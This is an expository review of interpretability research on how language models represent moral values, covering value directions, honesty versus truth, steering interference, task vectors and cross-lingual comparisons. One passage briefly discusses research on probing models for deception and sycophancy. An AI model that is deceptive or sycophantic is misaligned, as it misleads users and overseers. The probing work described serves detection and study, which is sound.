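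Values may also look related because they tend to appear in the same answers. Suppose that a model represents two values by perpendicular arrows u₁ and u₂ of length 1, and adds each arrow to its hidden state whenever its answer expresses that value. If the two values are equally common and their labels correlate at ρ across the answers, the differences of means are

v₁ = u₁ + ρu₂, v₂ = ρu₁ + u₂

and their cosine is 2ρ / (1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.3 gives a cosine of 0.55, and a correlation of −0.3 gives −0.55, although the model's own arrows are unrelated. Advice on getting a raise will often express both achievement and power and seldom benevolence. Three correlations of this kind already resemble part of the circle. Fitting all ten labels at once, instead of one at a time, would remove the effect.

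*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly suggests that features in a model may be entangled because they naturally correlate in language and thought. It draws on psychological research from the 1950s, in which people rated words on scales such as warm–cold and soft–hard. Three qualities summarized most of the ratings: how good, strong and active a thing seems. Benevolence and universalism sound good, power and achievement sound strong, and stimulation sounds more active than tradition. The plane that Han and colleagues found might therefore represent these general qualities. To test this, researchers could compute directions for goodness, strength and activity, remove them from the ten shared axes and fit the circle again.

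Yeste and Rosso provide a useful model for such controls. They trained a classifier to label the values in sentences and penalized errors more heavily the further apart the values were on the circle. The true order helped no more than a random one. In a second method, they kept the classifier unchanged and chose each sentence's labels jointly, favoring neighboring values over opposing ones. This made the labels more consistent with the circle only when they used the true order. The second result is less informative because they used the same circle to choose the labels and to judge them.

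### True statements and honest speakers

None of the ten definitions mentions honesty. Schwartz's original survey listed "honest" under benevolence, along with "loyal" and "forgiving", so his theory would place it opposite achievement. Under Moral Foundations Theory, though, the shopkeeper's lie about the repaired phone is a matter of fairness. To find out whether honesty is closer to benevolence or to fairness inside a model, we first need a direction that represents honesty rather than truth.

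Suppose the supplier hid the repair from the shopkeeper. The claim that the phone is new is still false, but the shopkeeper is honest. Now suppose the phone really is new, but the shopkeeper wrongly believes it has been repaired and sells it as new anyway. The shopkeeper is then dishonest, even though the claim is true.

Let t be what a claim's truth adds to a hidden state and s what the speaker's sincerity adds, with −t and −s for falsehood and insincerity. Comparing sincere true claims with lies gives

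(t + s) − (−t − s) = 2(t + s)

If t and s are perpendicular and equally long, this direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, and it will do well as a detector of either. Comparing honest mistakes with lies gives

(−t + s) − (−t − s) = 2s

which isolates sincerity, because both claims are false.

Truth is simpler to study than honesty, since a statement can be true or false without a speaker. Han and colleagues cite *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024), which found linear structure in models' representations of true and false statements. A direction computed from such statements estimates t and might not respond to lying.

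Dishonesty is easy to confuse with error. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies models after further training on wrong answers and calls the resulting difference between average activations a dishonesty direction. To test it, the researchers add the direction to an honest model and count its wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. But a model that has learned something false would also give wrong answers, so this test cannot distinguish dishonesty from error. A better test would first establish that the model can give the right answer in a neutral setting, and then check whether the direction predicts when it gives a different one.

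### Placing honesty among other values

Even directions built specifically for honesty depend on the method used to compute them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed directions for honesty and compassion in a Llama model and a Qwen model, once from contrasting examples and once with a linear probe. The average cosine between the two methods' directions was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in both models and for honesty in Llama, but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. Honest and dishonest examples also overlapped more along the honesty direction than compassionate and dismissive examples did along the compassion direction.

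A cosine of 0.80 leaves a lot of room for the relation to a third concept to change. Suppose that one estimate of the honesty direction has a cosine of 0.3 with fairness, and that the second estimate has a cosine of r with the first. The second estimate's cosine with fairness can then lie anywhere in the range

0.3r ± √(1 − 0.3²) · √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.80 this range runs from −0.33 to 0.81, and for r = 0.97 from about 0.06 to 0.52. The extremes are unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a single estimate would still be weak evidence that honesty is closer to fairness than to care. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of computing five directions for deception and comparing them. It does the same for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and for high-stakes situations. However,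 it chooses the layer separately for each behavior, and a comparison between deception and another trait should use directions from the same layer.

Han and colleagues made the same kind of cross-trait comparison for two other traits. They took persona vectors that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, which are directions for character traits, and measured their cosines with the vectors for benevolence and power in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

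| Trait | Benevolence, intrinsic | Benevolence, prompted | Power, intrinsic | Power, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Forgiveness | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.09 |

Benevolence is closer than power to both traits, as expected. But the prompted power vector has a cosine of 0.23 with altruism, compared with 0.03 for the intrinsic one. Han and colleagues point out that persona vectors also come from prompts that tell a model what character to adopt. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect following such a prompt.

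The same problem would arise if researchers computed an honesty direction by telling a model to be honest and a fairness direction by telling it to be fair. A safer method would use pairs of stories in which someone makes the same false claim and causes the same damage, once by lying and once by mistake. The falsehood and the damage would then cancel in the subtraction. If the resulting direction were still close to the harm or fairness direction, the similarity could not come simply from lies doing more damage than honest mistakes. Stories about painful truths and kind lies would be a further check, because honesty and care favor different choices in them.

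## Whether moral concepts combine

Telling a painful truth brings honesty into conflict with care, so a model reading about it has to represent both concepts. Moral concepts combine inside a model, or are compositional, if we can predict its representation of such a conflict from its separate representations of the two concepts. Researchers have tested this in three ways. They have computed a direction for texts about a conflict and measured how much of it lies in the plane spanned by the two concepts' directions. They have added several directions to the hidden states at once and checked whether each value keeps its own effect on the output. They have also trained copies of a model on different moral preferences and added together the resulting changes to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

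### Dilemmas and their two foundations

Reblitz-Richardson ran the plane test on the three OLMo models. The six foundations form 15 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 short dilemmas for each pair. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the approved procedure would mean hours more pain. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 16 dilemmas and their matched neutral texts, which gave a dilemma direction w of length 1.

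The score S is the squared length of the part of w that lies in the plane of the two foundation directions a and b. If a and b have a cosine of c, and w has cosines of p with a and q with b, then

S = (p² + q² − 2pqc) / (1 − c²)

Suppose all three cosines are 0.25. Then S is 0.10, so a tenth of the dilemma direction's squared length lies in the plane. If w were a + b scaled to length 1, p and q would both be 0.79 and S would be 1.

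In OLMo-2 1B, S averaged 0.118 when Reblitz-Richardson took the best layer for each pair. A random direction would score about 0.001, but all the moral directions share a component, so beating that is easy. A fairer comparison is with planes formed by two foundations that the dilemma does not involve, which scored 0.044. Choosing the best layer inflates the 0.118 figure. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.091 and 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.037 to 0.069 for the difference. The larger OLMo model and the mixture-of-experts model gave similar results.

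Dilemma directions are related specifically to their own two foundations, but about 88% of their squared length lies outside the plane spanned by those two foundations' directions. The other four foundations explain little of the rest, since using all six directions raised the layer average only from 0.091 to 0.109.

Dilemmas that share a foundation, such as care against authority and care against loyalty, also have more similar directions. Their average cosine was 0.273 at the layer with the largest difference, compared with 0.196 for dilemmas with no foundation in common. If every dilemma direction were simply the sum of two foundation directions, and all foundations had a cosine of c with one another, these values would be

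(1 + 3c) / (2 + 2c) with a shared foundation, and 2c / (1 + c) without one

At that layer c was 0.23, which gives predicted cosines of 0.69 and 0.38. Noise in the dilemma directions would shrink both cosines by the same factor, so their ratio is more informative. The predicted ratio is 1.8, and the measured ratio is 1.4. A true c of about 0.39 would give the measured ratio, and noise in the foundation directions could easily have reduced a c that high to 0.23. The measured cosines are therefore compatible with simple addition but do not establish it.

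### What lies outside the plane

Noise also lowers S. If, as before, foundation directions from two separate sets of 32 sentence pairs would have a cosine of 0.5, dilemma directions from sets of 16 would have a cosine of only about 0.33, because halving the number of texts doubles the variance of the noise. Even if the true dilemma direction were the sum of its two foundation directions, S would be only about 0.2. On these assumptions, the measured scores would mean that around half of the true direction lies in the plane.

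In the 7B model, dilemma directions had 9% of their squared length in the plane spanned by the directions for their foundations. For comparison, the same model's two loyalty directions, which came from separate text collections, had a cosine of 0.17. Only 3% of one direction's squared length therefore lies along the other, and it would be odd to conclude that the remaining 97% represents something beyond loyalty.

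Style probably accounts for another part of the remainder. The dilemmas are short narratives, whereas the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. Subtracting neutral text cancels style only if the neutral text is written in the same way, and the filters for dilemmas were looser, checking length, telltale words and duplicates but not similarity of meaning. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered all 21 directions, the six foundations separated from the 15 dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this separation to style, and it vanished when only the part of each direction within the space of the six foundations was kept.

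The same paper also attributes the remainder to "trade-off framing and tension" and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself" rather than a judgment already made. Discarding the remainder removes both style and tension, so the clustering cannot separate the two.

The other argument for tension is that both foundations contribute about equally. In the plane, the first foundation's share averaged 0.486, and it was between 0.40 and 0.58 in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception was fairness against sanctity, where sanctity dominated. But the dilemmas were written to involve both foundations, so a model that registered signs of care and signs of authority, with no representation of their conflict, would show the same balance. The probe also compares dilemmas with neutral texts, so it isn't set up to detect which side the model favors. Even if the model favored care in some stories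 and authority in others, the average over 20 stories could look balanced.

Four versions of the nurse's story would test for tension more directly. The nurse either eases or worsens the patient's pain, and either follows or breaks the rules. Let care add k or −k to the hidden state and authority add u or −u. If the model only adds, then the two versions with a conflict minus the two without one give

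[(k − u) + (−k + u)] − [(k + u) + (−k − u)] = 0

A consistent remainder across many stories would show that the model represents how the two concepts combine. The neutral texts and the narrative style would also cancel out.

### Adding several directions at once

Directions that overlap interfere when we add them. If we add directions d₁, d₂ and so on with strengths w₁, w₂ and so on, the hidden state moves along direction dⱼ by

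w₁(dⱼ·d₁) + w₂(dⱼ·d₂) + …

Pushing OLMo-2 1B one unit along loyalty would therefore also move it 0.33 units along authority. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, call this leakage and cancel it by multiplying the strengths by the inverse of the table of cosines. For two directions with a cosine of g, the corrected push toward the first is

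(d₁ − g·d₂) / (1 − g²)

which moves the state one unit along d₁ and not at all along d₂.

They tested the correction on 200 questions about climate policy, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Each trial targeted one value. Judges compared the steered answer with an unsteered one and chose which put more emphasis on a given value. If steering had no effect, they would choose the steered answer 50% of the time.

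| | Steered answer chosen, intended value | Steered answer chosen, other values | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |

The correction helped, but leakage does not explain these numbers well. The other values had not risen on average without the correction, and with it they fell below their level in unsteered answers, although the formula predicts no change. An answer has limited room, so more emphasis on one value may leave less for the rest.

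Pan and colleagues also found that the directions that best detect a value differ from those they use for steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probe directions for the four values were nearly perpendicular to one another, while directions from comparing value-laden personas with neutral prompts had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. The cosine between the two kinds of direction was only 0.01 to 0.09. Some of the overlap among the persona directions may come from adopting any persona, like the common component in the prompted Schwartz values. Steering with the probe directions produced a difference of 5.8 points, almost the same as with the uncorrected persona directions, although Pan and colleagues call the probe directions causally inert. The low cosines between probe and persona directions still suggest caution about the dilemma experiment, which used probe directions and so may be weak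 evidence about how moral directions combine in steering.

Values can interfere even when their directions do not overlap. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers fit each direction to unsteered hidden states, so a direction for a later layer may no longer fit once steering at an early layer has shifted those states. Vectors also differ in length, and *ORBIT* (2026) notes that the longer ones can dominate a sum. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes the directions perpendicular before adding them and still finds interference, for example between warmth and sycophancy. Some texts written to show one of these traits also show the other, and making the directions perpendicular can't fix that.

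The same problem appears in attention heads. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on each head in six models and ranked the heads by how well they revealed honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness. In heads that ranked highly for both honesty and harmlessness, the directions for the two values were mostly near perpendicular, but in a few heads they conflicted, at angles of 90 to 120 degrees. Suppressing the heads for any one of the three values still affected the other two, because it removed everything those heads carry. Part of this effect is general damage to the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the top 15% of honesty heads cut the honesty score from 0.61 to 0.14, and suppressing the same number of random heads cut it to 0.41.

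Some interference may reflect real relations between values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to express several values at once, without adding any directions. Similar values combined roughly additively, while opposed values traded off. With five targets, the value requested most strongly dominated. Asking for caring and dependability, two parts of benevolence, produced benevolence about as well as asking for it directly. Abootorabi and colleagues found that pushing a model toward one Schwartz value could raise compatible values and lower opposed ones, as the theory predicts. A method that removed every such side effect would also remove these relations.

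### Building one conflict from others

If values combine, we should be able to work out how a model represents honesty against privacy from conflicts that involve only one of them. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested this with ten values and 16 pairs in five instruct models. Their requests put two values in tension, such as asking for a glowing review of a café that the user has never visited. A language model judged how far each answer preserved each value. In the simplest version, all conflicts share one axis u, each value i has a number λᵢ, and the direction for preferring i to j is

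(λᵢ − λⱼ) · u

Che and Wu estimated u and the numbers from other pairs, then predicted which value would win in a pair they left out. The average AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. They also steered Qwen2.5-7B on eight pairs. Directions built from other pairs shifted the judged balance by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones.

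This success depends less on combining values than it seems to. With a single axis, every conflict lies in one of two opposite directions, so combining the values only determines which way to push. Seven of the eight steered pairs set helpfulness or autonomy against another value, and the axis may mostly run from doing what the user wants to being careful. Removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal, so the axis does not represent refusal alone.

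Prediction was weaker for conflicts between two protective values, which need finer distinctions. When Che and Wu extrapolated from ten pairs to new ones, they reversed the order of honesty and privacy, and of fairness and privacy. Only one of the ten pairs involved privacy, so the number for privacy was poorly determined. Adding more pairs improved the prediction for honesty and privacy. For fairness and privacy, the directions in two models were almost perpendicular to the shared axis, so even the correct sign would have helped little.

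### Adding changes in the weights

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) tested whether moral concepts combine in the weights. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 dilemmas, 4,000 for each pair of honesty, justice and autonomy, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. Each dilemma has two options, one for each value in the pair. The categories are not always distinct. In one example, a teenager could keep a sibling's secret about homework, which is described as fair in the story but classed as respect for autonomy in the explanation. An automated check proposed edits to about a third of the dilemmas.

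They first gave the dilemmas to GPT-5-mini, with and without an instruction about which value to prioritize. The table shows the percentage of choices that favored the named value or followed the instruction.

| Language | Honesty over justice | Justice over autonomy | Honesty over autonomy | Told to put honesty over justice | Told to put justice over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.8 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 72.8 |
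| Hindi | 64.5 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| Spanish | 58.8 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 |
| Arabic | 60.5 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 79.8 | 72.2 |
| Chinese | 62.0 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 92.2 | 91.8 |

Without instructions, the model ranked honesty first, justice second and autonomy third in every language. If each value had a fixed strength, the odds of preferring honesty to autonomy would be the product of the odds in the first two columns. This predicts 75% in English and 83% in Hindi, but the actual figures were 70% and 73%. The predictions are also too high in the other three languages. The order of the preferences is therefore more consistent than their strengths, although an exact match is unlikely because each pair of values has its own stories.

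Instructions worked worst in Hindi. Agarwal and Choudhury attribute the drop from 64.5% to 61.8% when they told the model to favor honesty to confusion, but a 2.7-point drop on 400 dilemmas could be chance. The clearer result is that the instruction had almost no effect in Hindi and a large one in Chinese. For the other two pairs of values, the model followed instructions at least 88% of the time, except when told in Hindi to put autonomy over honesty (75%). Because the stories are translations, these results concern the effect of language rather than cultural differences.

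To change preferences in the weights, they trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to favor one value in a pair. The trained models chose the intended option in over 98% of test dilemmas and over 90% of a small human-written set. A task vector is a model's weights after training minus its weights before training. Subtracting the task vector for honesty over justice from the original model produced unusable answers instead of the expected preference for justice. The original models mostly picked the first option, so training had also taught them how to do the task, and subtraction reversed that too.

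They estimated this general skill by averaging the task vectors of two models with opposite preferences on another pair of values, so that the preferences canceled. They then removed the skill from the first task vector and reversed only the remainder. In the larger model, this method reached at least 97% of the accuracy of direct training, except for honesty and justice in Hindi, where it reached 85%. In the smaller model, it reached at least 80%.

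A model that prefers honesty to justice and justice to autonomy should also prefer honesty to autonomy. But models made by combining the first two preferences chose almost at random, even after an extensive search for the best strengths. Agarwal and Choudhury attribute this to the angles between the task vectors, which were all above 80 degrees and which they call close to perpendicular.

Perpendicular vectors are not what consistent values would produce. Suppose that honesty, justice and autonomy each correspond to a fixed change in the weights, h, j and a, all equally long and mutually perpendicular. The two preferences are then h − j and j − a, and their sum is h − a, as it should be. Their cosine is

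(h − j)·(j − a) / (√2 · √2) = −1/2

which is an angle of 120 degrees. An angle near 90 degrees suggests that the two training runs did not use the same change for justice. It may also reflect chance differences between runs, because two models trained on the same preference from different random starting points could have nearly perpendicular task vectors too. Measuring that angle would show how much the result says about values.

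This failure does not contradict Che and Wu's partial success with hidden states. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared 38 sets of weight changes with the hidden states they produced. The training objective could be identified from either, but their geometries were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.1. Even the successful reversals may be narrower than they look, since Agarwal and Choudhury tested them only on two-option questions like those used in training. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) reports that combined models can show no interference on prompts in the training format but show it on plain text.

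## The same concept in different languages, measured inside the model

A multilingual model represents English and Chinese in the same space, so we can ask whether fairness has the same direction in both languages. We can also ask whether fairness has the same relation to care, loyalty and authority in both. The two answers can differ, and researchers have mostly studied the first question.

### Direction agreement and pattern agreement

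Suppose the English directions for three concepts lie in a plane, and the Chinese directions are the same three directions rotated by 90 degrees.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0° | 90° |
| Fairness | 40° | 130° |
| Authority | 100° | 190° |

Each English arrow is perpendicular to the Chinese arrow for the same concept, but the angles between the concepts are the same in both languages. The cosine is 0.77 for care and fairness, 0.50 for fairness and authority, and −0.17 for care and authority. Comparing single arrows would wrongly match care in Chinese with authority in English, because those two arrows are only 10 degrees apart.

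The same holds in any number of dimensions. If Q is a rotation, then

(Qvᵢ)·(Qvⱼ) = vᵢ·vⱼ

for every pair of concepts, while the cosine between vᵢ and Qvᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1.

If every concept has the same direction in English and French, the cosines between concepts are also the same in both languages. If the directions are only similar, those cosines can differ considerably. A cosine of 0.95 between the English and French directions for a concept means an angle of about 18 degrees. If two concepts each shift by that much, the angle between them can change by up to 36 degrees, so a pair with a cosine of 0.30 in English could have a cosine anywhere from −0.32 to 0.81 in French. If the shifts were random and unrelated, the cosine would stay near 0.27.

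Rotations like this do occur between models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied models each trained on a single language. After a suitable rotation, one model's representation of a text was usually closest to the other model's representation of its translation, and more flexible mappings did worse at finding the match. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, also found that separately trained English, Chinese and French models arrive at similar spaces, especially in their middle layers. To improve judgments of whether claims are true, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) centers the hidden states for another language and rotates them to match the English ones. A rotation discards no information, so any improvement must come from the change of coordinates. These studies cover general text and factual claims,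 but they make it risky to conclude from a low cosine similarity that a model understands fairness differently in two languages.

### Seven value concepts in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of value concepts across languages, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 2, the first Qwen chat models and BLOOMZ, all of which newer models have since replaced. The seven concepts were commonsense morality, deontology (duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. For each concept, they took pairs of English texts, one good and one bad, and translated them into 15 other languages with Google Translate. They then computed the concept's vector in each language as the difference between the model's mean activations on the good and bad texts.

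They scored each vector by how often it ranked the good text of an unseen pair above the bad one, where guessing gives 50%. Most scores were well above that, but some are too high to reflect values alone. Llama 2 7B reached 94% for harmfulness in Chichewa, a language missing from its listed training data, but only 54% for utilitarianism. The harmfulness pairs set a harmful request against an unrelated harmless one, so length, format or borrowed technical words may have been enough to tell them apart. The concept of fairness is narrow, since its pairs contrast stereotyped sentences with unstereotyped ones, such as a mother cooking in the kitchen and a mother doing yard work.

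Vectors for the same concept in different languages were most similar in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) shows a similar pattern for ordinary sentences, with translations easiest to distinguish from unrelated sentences in the middle layers. Near the input and output, a model handles the words of a particular language, so comparisons there probably understate what the languages share.

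Agreement was weakest between languages with a lot of training text and languages with little. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English, and its English vectors differed somewhat from those of the other languages, which resembled one another. In BLOOMZ, whose training text was more balanced, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up half a percent of the text or less. Tamil and Telugu still agreed closely with each other, as did Swahili and Chichewa, and each pair belongs to one language family.

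Xu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether a vector from one language could classify texts in another at least as well as that language's own vector. Transfer worked mostly from languages with a lot of training text to languages with little. It also depended on how well the model recognized the concepts in each language. In Llama 2 7B, about 55% of transfers succeeded when the source language had the higher accuracy, and only about 6% when it had the lower. The figures for the largest BLOOMZ model were about 68% and 33%. Part of this imbalance comes from the test itself, as they acknowledge, because a poor vector is easier to match. Adding English vectors to Llama 2's hidden states also changed its behavior in other languages, which suggests that the overlap has practical effects.

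### What English and French share

The same study contains one hint about pattern agreement. As a check on the cosine measure, it compares vectors for the same concept and for different concepts in English and French:

| Model | Same concept, English and French | Different concepts, both English | Different concepts, English and French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
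| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

All seven vectors run from bad texts to good ones, so a common component of approval could explain why different concepts have cosines of about 0.5. It could also account for some of the agreement between English and French. To find out how much, we can split each vector into a common part and an individual part, as before. If the French concepts are as similar to one another as the English ones, the individual parts of Llama 2's English and French vectors have a cosine of roughly

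(0.95 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.93

The same calculation gives 0.94 for Qwen and 0.82 for BLOOMZ. English and French therefore share much more than general approval in these models.

The last two columns of the table are also close to each other, as we would expect if the pattern held in both languages. But they are averages, so they don't show whether the same pairs of concepts are close in both. Correlating the 21 cosines among the English vectors with the 21 among the French vectors would test this, and the vectors already exist.

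Agreement between English and French can be lower. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) computed a direction from unpleasant to pleasant using nine emotion stories per language. The cosine was 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and 0.16 between English and French. These results don't contradict the higher values, because nine stories give a noisy direction and the models were different. But they suggest that the higher values depend on having hundreds or thousands of matched texts.

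### What translation holds fixed

Translating every text is a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, because the situations stay the same, but it also removes cultural differences. A Swahili translation of an English sentence about a bus driver's duties still reflects an English speaker's idea of those duties. Xu, Dong and colleagues accept this limit and leave cultural differences to later work.

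Shared situations also raise the cosines. Suppose that a share τ of a vector's squared length comes from the topics of the texts, that the rest represents the concept, and that the two parts are perpendicular. If translation preserves the topic part exactly and the concept parts have a cosine of r in the two languages, then

measured cosine = (1 − τ) · r + τ

With τ = 0.5, a true agreement of 0.3 would appear as 0.65, and no agreement at all would appear as 0.5.

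Even within English, the topic and style of the texts can strongly affect the directions found. Reblitz-Richardson's two English text collections gave directions with a cosine of at most 0.21 for the same foundation, whereas Xu, Dong and colleagues found about 0.95 between English and translated French. Changing the texts apparently altered the directions far more than changing the language did. The studies used different models and concepts, and one of the English collections was very small, but shared content probably explains much of the agreement between translated sets.

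A study of Polish shows how easily we can mistake a translation effect for a cultural one. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) used a language model to translate into Polish about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that were already labeled for the five moral foundations. It then converted both versions into vectors with LaBSE, an encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. The similarities among the English posts closely matched those among the Polish ones, with a score of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match up to rotation and scale. The score measures agreement between patterns of posts, and LaBSE's training makes a high score more likely.

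Classifiers for each foundation did almost as well in Polish as in English. The largest gap in AUC was for authority, at 0.016 for Reddit and 0.019 for Twitter, compared with 0.001 to 0.014 for the other foundations. Skórski attributes this gap to a difference in how Polish speakers express authority. But no Polish speaker wrote or labeled any of the posts, so the data include no examples of how Polish speakers express authority. Cues lost in translation, or a weaker encoder for Polish, would explain the gap more simply.

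When the texts are first written in another language, they describe different people's situations. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas about twelve values that they call Chinese Social Values, including harmony, patriotism and integrity. A language model wrote the dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, and graduate students filtered them and checked the translations. Directions computed from the Chinese texts also shifted the models' answers toward these values in five other languages, which is evidence that the directions overlap somewhat across languages. However, the opposing option in each dilemma usually involved selfish or short-term gain, so a general direction from selfish to public-spirited behavior could have produced the same result for all twelve values. The study does not compare how the values relate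 to one another in different languages.

### Probes trained in English and tested in Chinese

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, started from separate English and Chinese dictionaries of moral words instead of translating directly. The Chinese dictionary includes concepts specific to Chinese culture. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote sentences around these words, giving each opening a virtuous ending and a matching bad one. One English example begins at an animal shelter and ends with the speaker either volunteering to help or ignoring the animals. The final set had 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples.

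They trained probes on the hidden states of a Llama-3.1 model for ten concepts, the virtue and the vice of each of the five foundations. Each probe had to distinguish its concept from the other nine. This makes transfer between languages more informative than in the study of seven values, since a general detector of approval could not pass. Hu, Zeng and colleagues then measured

δ = accuracy of the English probe on Chinese − accuracy of the Chinese probe on English

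A negative value means that the Chinese probe transferred better. The four clearest asymmetries, with the explanations that the paper offers, were:

| Concept | δ | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese care includes the Confucian idea of *ren*, a broad benevolence |
| Loyalty, vice | −0.29 | Chinese betrayal covers duties to family and group, not only broken agreements |
| Sanctity, virtue | +0.30 | English draws on a wide range of religious writing |
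| Authority, virtue | +0.22 | English authority is general, while Chinese authority is tied to filial piety |

The vices of sanctity transferred well both ways. Those of fairness and authority, along with the virtues of loyalty, transferred poorly both ways.

The cultural explanations assume that a probe for a broader concept will detect the narrower version, but not the reverse. That is possible, but the explanations are too flexible to test it. In them, filial duty makes the Chinese concept of loyalty broader but the Chinese concept of authority narrower. Without independent evidence of which concept is broader, for example from bilingual speakers, almost any result could be explained this way.

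Differences between the dictionaries are a simpler explanation. The Chinese dictionary lists an idiom for refusing bribes under loyalty, though an English speaker would probably count it as fairness. It also lists political demonstrations under the vices of authority. If an English loyalty probe doesn't classify a sentence about an honest official as loyalty, it is wrong only according to the Chinese dictionary. The dictionary may well reflect how Chinese speakers classify these acts, so culture could still be the ultimate cause. But the difference would then be in the labels, and the model might represent an honest official the same way in both languages.

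Some of the sentences may also be flawed, since the researchers did not have people check them on a large scale. One English example for the vices of loyalty has the speaker criticize an "infidel" for undermining the group's goals, which sounds more loyal than disloyal. The corresponding Chinese example has the speaker plunder the country's resources during a crisis. Mislabeled sentences can weaken a probe in training and lower its score in testing, so they could push δ either way.

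The Chinese probes were also trained on more than twice as many samples as the English probes. The extra data may have helped them with care and betrayal, but it cannot explain why the English probes did better with sanctity and authority.

A probe's cutoff can create an asymmetry even if the direction is identical in both languages. Suppose that sentences with and without a concept have bell-shaped scores, with averages d spreads above and below the ideal cutoff. If the probe's actual cutoff is off by s spreads, and the two groups are equally large, its accuracy is

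[Φ(d + s) + Φ(d − s)] / 2

Suppose d is 2.5 in English and 1 in Chinese, and all the Chinese scores lie 2 spreads higher than the English ones. Each probe works well in its own language, with accuracies of 99% for English and 84% for Chinese. But the English probe is only 58% accurate on Chinese, while the Chinese probe is 85% accurate on English. This gives a δ of −0.27, close to the value for care, even though neither concept is broader than the other.

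Such shifts caused Reblitz-Richardson's loyalty and authority probes to fall close to chance on a new style of text. Using the AUC instead of accuracy would remove the effect of the cutoff. We would also need each concept's accuracy within each language. A single classifier for all ten concepts reached about 66% accuracy in English and 63% in Chinese, where guessing gives 10%. So the Chinese sentences were not much harder overall, but individual concepts could still differ a good deal.

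To separate language from content, researchers could translate the English-dictionary sentences into Chinese and the Chinese-dictionary sentences into English, then test all four sets. If the asymmetry for care depended on which dictionary the sentences came from, it would come from what they describe, but if it depended on the language, it would come from how the model processes Chinese.

### Comparing the whole table of relations

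No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the full table of relations among moral concepts between languages inside a model, or to have computed moral directions from texts that native speakers wrote independently in each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes human judgments collected natively in each language, but compares them with models' verdicts, not with hidden states.

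The closest comparison of whole tables of similarities concerns basic vocabulary. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, took 196 words such as body parts, colors and numbers in 81 languages, and fed each word on its own into two older multilingual models. For each language, they measured the similarity between the words in all 19,110 pairs, then correlated the rankings of these similarities between languages. The average correlation was only about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The agreement was clearly above chance, since none of 2,000 random relabelings within each group of words matched it.

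The correlations were higher for the group that Wang and colleagues call sociocultural (0.13 and 0.08) than for words about nature and motion (0.08 and 0.02). In both models, the sociocultural relations also differed more between languages spoken further apart. This group consists mostly of colors, numbers, tools, times and everyday actions, so it has less to do with morality than its name suggests. The low correlations probably understate what the languages share, because a single word without context gives a model little information, and Wang and colleagues used the last layer, although agreement tends to peak in the middle ones.

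The evidence on emotions is more encouraging. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that emotion words in both English and Chinese vary inside language models along two main dimensions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to agitated. Moral concepts in both languages might similarly share a broad dimension from disapproval to approval. The languages could still differ in whether fairness lies closer to care or to authority.

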